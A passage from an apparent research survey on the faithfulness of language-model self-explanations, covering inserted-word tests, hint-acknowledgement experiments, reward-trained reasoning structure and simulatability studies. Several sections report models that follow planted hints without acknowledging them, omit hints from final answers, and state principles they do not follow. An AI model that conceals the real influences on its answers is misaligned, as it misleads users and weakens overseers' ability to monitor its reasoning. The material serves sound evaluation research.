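One reply to their argument is that failing the test is still evidence of an incomplete explanation, even if passing it by mentioning the inserted word is only weak evidence of a faithful one. If inserting "greasy" changes the answer, the word had a causal effect on the model, whatever the pathway, and an explanation that leaves it out has omitted something that made a difference. This reply does not settle every case. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the inserted word might shift the model's attention to other parts of the input, which then determine the answer.

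Wang and Atanasova give another, practical reply. They cite CC-SHAP but chose the inserted-word test because it judges each explanation without human annotation. They still call the result unfaithfulness, although they list their reliance on one test as a limitation. Zhao and Daumé take a view closer to Parcalabescu and Frank's. They call consistency a necessary condition and ran the student experiment because more consistent explanations might not be more faithful.

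The stricter standard also has a problem. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that even with full access to a model, it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer may differ from those behind its explanation before the explanation stops being faithful. Until someone specifies that limit, looking inside the model cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful either. For many purposes, an explanation that correctly predicts how the model's behaviour changes may be enough.

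### Rewarding a structure

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to build consistency into reasoning that comes before the answer. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to divide their work into labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts, makes a plan, reasons through it and gives the answer. It then assesses its own solution and states its confidence from 0 to 10.

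The models first learned this format from about 8,000 solutions, all of which had passed an answer filter like STaR's. They then practised on 2,000 further problems, with a reward made of four equally weighted parts:

R = ¼ (r_correct + r_structure + r_reference + r_confidence)

The first part is 1 if the answer is correct, and the second is 1 if every section appears once and in order. The third gives a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the reasoning. The fourth is

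r_confidence = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence divided by 10, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 9 out of 10 gets 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. Over many problems, it does best by stating its true chance of being right.

None of the four parts compares the explanation with what led the model to its answer. The reference reward does not even check whether the model used the facts it mentions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it helped raise the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning that named the facts section from 31.8% to 86.6%. The share that kept to the listed facts, as judged by another language model, QwQ-32B, rose only from 99% to 100%. This second share had almost no room to rise, but the comparison shows that a model can refer to its facts much more often without following them any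 more closely. Sun and colleagues report from a separate analysis that the references fit their context.

QwQ-32B checks whether parts of the text are consistent with each other. A model could still have settled on its answer before writing a plan that it then follows perfectly. Sun and colleagues report an 18.8% improvement in faithfulness, which matches the average percentage-point rise in how often the models acknowledged a planted hint they had used.

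The most relevant evidence on causal influence is an experiment in which corrupting the restated problem, the facts or the plan reportedly reduced accuracy sharply, so the models were evidently using the text in those sections. But a misleading fact could lower accuracy even on a problem the model would have solved without listing any facts. The same limitation applies to the experiment in which Rajani and colleagues gave BERT misleading explanations.

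ReFIne's confidence scores were much better calibrated than those of comparison models trained only for correct answers. On GSM8K, the calibration error was 0.043 for the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model and 0.708 for its counterpart. Since models of this size solve most GSM8K problems, an error that large probably means the counterpart's confidence scores were far too low. As with EpiCaR, good calibration does not show whether the reasoning explains the answer.

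### Information the words do not express

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) examines a language model's internals while the model writes a rationale. After the rationale, the model states a short claim in a fixed format, and a program determines the correct claim. For code, the claims cover properties such as how running time grows with input size. For mathematical proofs, the claim is whether the proof checker Lean accepts the proof.

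The researchers averaged the model's internal states over the words of the rationale and trained a simple classifier to predict the program's verdict from the result. They trained the language model at the same time, with a combined loss:

L = L_text + λ₁ L_claim + λ₂ L_consistency

The first term rewards predicting the next word, the second rewards a correct claim when the task includes one, and the third rewards internal states from which the classifier can read the verdict.

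On code, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 28.6% without the third term, but the written explanations were still usually wrong. For selection sort, the model correctly gave a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the length. The explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of the examples the researchers reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

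The training data partly guaranteed this result. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on code paired with explanations of other programs, so it learned to write fluent but irrelevant prose. They also use "unfaithful" only to mean that the prose and the claim describe different algorithms. The experiment shows that a model can have the correct verdict in its internal states and still write an incorrect explanation, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary models. Increasing the weight of the consistency term by a factor of up to 10,000 did not improve the prose. The classifier became perfect within the first pass through the data, which left almost no error for the extra weight to act on.

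A classifier that reads a model's internal states on a rationale can also misjudge what the rationale describes. The researchers paired valid proofs with rationales that called them invalid, and invalid proofs with rationales that called them valid. The classifier's verdict matched the rationale's every time, because it had learned to detect the verdict stated in the text rather than whether the proof was valid.

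Their best test of causal influence used artificial examples and models with only two layers. They replaced the internal states after the first layer, at the rationale's positions, with those from a different example, a technique called activation patching. If the rationale influences the claim, the model should make the other example's claim. It did so in 73% to 89% of cases for models trained with the consistency term, and in 31% for a model trained without it. Each figure comes from 64 pairs of examples.

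This is direct evidence that what happens at the rationale's positions can determine the claim. It does not show that the words themselves gave the reason, because the internal states at those positions can carry information the words do not express. In the selection sort example, the model made the right claim about running time after writing a sentence that contradicted it.

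## Testing explanations against the model's behaviour

Zelikman and colleagues inferred that a hint had probably determined the answer "train station" because the model's preceding rationale was about airports. Other researchers test for this deliberately by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Unlike activation patching, this requires only the model's text, so it also works on closed models.

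Suppose a model answers "castle" to the question about the frightened king. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor believes the answer is "fort", and the model answers "fort". If its explanation mentions only that forts have thick walls, it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models reasoning tasks from BBH and biased the prompts, for example by arranging the answers in a positional pattern or attributing an answer to a supposed expert. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these biases systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

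In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the design to reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

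Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available parameters, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were text. The sixth only moved the wrong answer to the top of the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis.

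Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed to the one the hint pointed to:

a_hint ≠ a_base and a_hint = a_target

Here a_base is the answer without the hint, a_hint is the answer with it, and a_target is the answer the hint suggested. A case is a failure if it meets both conditions and the reasoning does not acknowledge the hint. If the model ignored the hint or switched to some other answer, the case counts as neither a failure nor a success.

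The five text hints influenced 10,276 answers, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

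For each hint, the last two columns of the table give two measurements of the percentage of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Answers influenced | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword rules and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
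| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

### How the judge affects the result

The two measurements differ because they use different standards. In the first, keyword rules passed any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", and the panel judged only the rest. In the second, Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. A model that notes the professor's opinion and then claims to have chosen "fort" because of its walls passes the first test but may fail the second. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest of the 12 models by the first method (98.9%) but seventh by the second (68.3%).

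A mention of the professor helps someone checking the reasoning, even if the model writes that it ignored the opinion, because it shows that there was a hint. A faithful explanation would also have to include that the hint changed the answer.

Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Anthropic had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A percentage from one of these experiments therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so the higher percentages of 2026 are not evidence that newer models explain themselves more faithfully.

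Some of the apparent failures to acknowledge a hint may also be due to chance. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. If an answer changed to the suggested one for this reason, the hint had no influence and the model had nothing to acknowledge. Young used settings meant to make the output repeatable, but ran each question without a hint only once, so the size of this effect is unknown.

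The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place, shifted only 186 answers to it. This allows a rough estimate of the effect of chance. If chance produced that many changes with every hint, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint in those cases, the true rate would be about 50% instead of 35.5% for the "earlier conversation" hint and about 84% instead of 79.4% for the improperly obtained answer. The difference between the two hints would shrink from about 44 to about 34 percentage points.

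All these figures are for the reasoning text, which users may not see. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, not just mentions of the hint. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines whether the visible answer acknowledges the same influences as the reasoning.

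### What silence about a hint leaves open

A model that fails the test has left something out of its explanation, but the rest of the reasoning it gave may still have contributed to the answer. The model in the invented example might have rejected the deck of cards and the other unsuitable options for exactly the reasons it gave, then used the professor's opinion to choose between "castle" and "fort" without mentioning it. A model can also pass by mentioning the professor, even if it made up the rest of its explanation.

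This objection is weaker when the model answered correctly without the hint. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so if the model switched from a correct answer to the hinted one, its argument for the new answer must contain a false claim or a bad step. The hint is the most likely cause of that error, and a reader who doesn't know about the hint would look for the cause elsewhere.

Researchers have to change the other steps to find out whether they matter. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. Young reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. A failed hint test therefore cannot show that a model's reasoning is useless in general.

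Results for misleading hints may not apply to helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

Young also cites an argument that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully reflect the model's internal computation, as long as it gives enough signs of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less monitorable.

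### Inserted words

Hints like the professor's opinion are easy to notice, and few ordinary questions contain anything similar. The inserted-word test makes a smaller change. An explanation fails if the inserted word changed the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. Atanasova and colleagues first ran the test on T5-base, which they had trained on human explanations.

Because a copy of the whole question would always pass, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also took into account whether explanations mention words that made little difference. In a larger study, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compared the original test with this refinement and a simpler version of it:

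Original test = E(M | D = 1)

Refined test = corr(M, C)

Simpler version = corr(M, D)

M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the word changed the answer and 0 otherwise. C measures how far the word shifted the probabilities of the possible answers, even if the top answer stayed the same. If "greasy" lowers the probability of "have fun" from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises that of "indigestion" from 0.2 to 0.5, C is 0.3.

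The first formula gives the share of influential words that the explanations mention. The other two give a correlation, which is positive only if the explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80. The original test gives 75%, and the simpler version gives a correlation of 0.42. If the explanations repeated every question in full, the original test would give 100%, but there would be no correlation.

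The refined test needs the probability of each answer, which developers of closed models do not always provide. The simpler version needs only the text, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in the refined scores. The original test accounted for only 6%, so a good result on it is weak evidence that explanations identify the words that matter.

Siegel and colleagues tested 31 pairs of models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Each pair was a pretrained model, which learns only to continue text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. The models answered questions from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence violates common sense. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% of altered sentences that another model judged most natural, and tested 20,000 insertions per dataset.

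Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations by these tests. In the Qwen 2.5 family, for example, larger models' explanations included more of the influential words and fewer of the unimportant ones. Length alone would not explain this result, because longer explanations tend to include more words of both kinds.

Length did account for much of the difference between pretrained and instruction-trained models. The pretrained models imitated the human explanations in their prompts, which were long for ECQA and short for the other two datasets. Their explanations therefore mentioned more words on ECQA and fewer on the others, both words that made a difference and words that did not. Siegel and colleagues found limited evidence that instruction training improved explanations beyond changing how many words of both kinds they mentioned. Similarly, Wang and Atanasova's measure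 does not show whether explanations rewritten with SR-NLE's word lists also mentioned more words that made no difference.

The improvement with size may not come from better self-knowledge either. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution, a capable model will rely on the same factors as a person. If the model has learned to give explanations people find plausible, its explanations will then cite the right factors even without access to how it reached its answer. They would no longer be accurate when the model relies on something people would not expect or approve of, which is when a faithful explanation matters most. The researchers propose testing models on problems with several plausible solutions, or in situations that reward them for hiding what they relied on.

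The test can also give misleading results. If an input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting a second one may have little effect, even if the model relies on both. An explanation that uses "oily" instead of "greasy" to describe the hamburger fails, but one that mentions "greasy" only as irrelevant passes.

### Predicting answers to new inputs

Simulatability experiments measure how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers, rather than whether it omits one particular thing. Hase and colleagues had the observer predict the same answer that was being explained, so they had to correct for leakage, where the explanation gives that answer away. More recent experiments mostly test predictions about other inputs, whose answers the explanation cannot simply state.

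Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that tests based on misleading prompts or reasoning errors will become uninformative as models improve and stop making those mistakes. The 12 models in Young's experiment still made such mistakes, following about a third of the text hints.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, is given the patient, the decision and another patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts the first model's decision for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers took both patients from real data, since random changes can produce impossible cases. Other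 tasks involved income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and all the tasks together used 7,000 pairs.

The normalized simulatability gain is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Acc_with and Acc_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanations. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 0.30.

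Explanations raised the five predictors' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the closed models.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

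This is good evidence that the explanations contain more than general knowledge of heart disease or incomes. But a model might consistently give great weight to age, and this tendency could shape both its decisions and its explanations. The explanations would then help to predict its decisions even if the model had no access to how it made any particular one. That lack of access may not matter to a user who only wants to predict the model's decisions.

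Some explanations made predictions worse. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the larger and closed models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, so that swerving would kill the men, it swerved.

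The explanation stated a principle that the model did not follow when the sexes changed. However, such cases do not seem typical of the misleading explanations. For income predictions, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education, but differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information, and are not generally hiding social bias.

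### When the predictor is a person

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, and 28 volunteers predicted its answers to altered versions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

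The abstract reports that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and model judges. For people, the gain depended on how the researchers had altered the question. Accuracy rose 6 points when they added background facts, but it did not improve with questions written by Llama-3.3 and fell 2 points with those written by GPT-3.5. Model judges gained much more, about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models. The model judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing, so results from model judges are a poor substitute for testing people.

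The volunteers' comments help explain the difference between their confidence and their accuracy. They did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. In other cases, they abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One volunteer noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

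The type of task matters too. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied longer outputs, whose exact wording nobody could predict. They split each explanation into points and measured its precision, the share of those points that the model followed when it responded to a new, similar input.

In one example, a patient had had a runny nose and sneezing for over three months. The explanation for the model's advice included an endoscopy or scan, a test for bacterial infection and a saline nasal rinse. For another patient with the same symptoms, the model recommended an antihistamine and a saline rinse. Only the rinse reappeared out of the explanation's three points, so the precision was 0.33.

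Student annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on medical advice and on summaries of news articles. For summaries, average precision was 0.81 when the model explained before responding and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. In a larger test with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, three other models scored 0.66 to 0.93 on summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 on medical advice.

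Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models are better at describing a skill, such as summarizing, than at explaining advice that draws on stored knowledge. But they report no comparison with predictions people made without explanations. Most readers would expect a news summary to include the main event anyway, so a precision of 0.89 does not show how much the explanation helped. The prompts also encouraged general explanations for summaries and specific ones for medical advice, and a general point is easier to follow on a new input.

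GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into points. The annotators found that it did this correctly for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones, which further weakens the medical results, although the researchers think most of the errors concerned minor details. Several treatments may also be reasonable for the same symptoms, so different advice for the second patient does not prove that the explanation of the first patient's advice was false.

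### Credit for explaining, and use without it

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that an explanation's ability to improve predictions does not show that it captures the real reason for a decision. The paper is about models that explain human decisions, such as choices between gambles. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining what produced it. A model can do the first two by matching patterns in people's choices and then adding familiar terms from psychology.

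Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will refuse a gamble and writes that the person is averse to losses. Wang would require a precise claim, here that sensitivity to losses led to the refusal, before crediting the model with an explanation. Researchers should then test that claim directly, for instance by presenting the same amounts as gains instead of losses. They should also check whether a weaker system could pass the same test, such as one that receives the predicted choice and makes up a reason. They should credit the model only for the kind of task and people they tested.

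The same standard can apply to a model's explanations of its own answers, although Wang does not set out to judge those. Mayne and colleagues compare a model's explanations with those from other models. This is a test against a weaker rival of this kind, because the other model had the answer but had not produced it by the same process. Human ratings of plausibility, such as those for KACE and XplainLLM, include no such test.

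Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They doubt that current tests can establish faithfulness, because a model's answer can vary from run to run or change when a comma is missing. The answer can also stay the same after researchers remove the words that should matter, because the model relies on what it learned in training. This last case is a weak argument against the tests. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation may be unfaithful if it attributes an answer to words whose removal makes no difference.

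They describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and write that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, whether or not the explanations reveal how the model reached its conclusion. These two recommendations conflict unless one specifies what the explanation is for. A doctor can check the clinical evidence a model gives for a diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis in some other way, but an auditor who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application needs the actual reason.

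Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, including how accurate the decisions are and how often people wrongly override a model's advice, though they offer no experiment of their own. Such studies would have to measure the decisions and not just people's confidence, which can rise far more than accuracy, as it did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.
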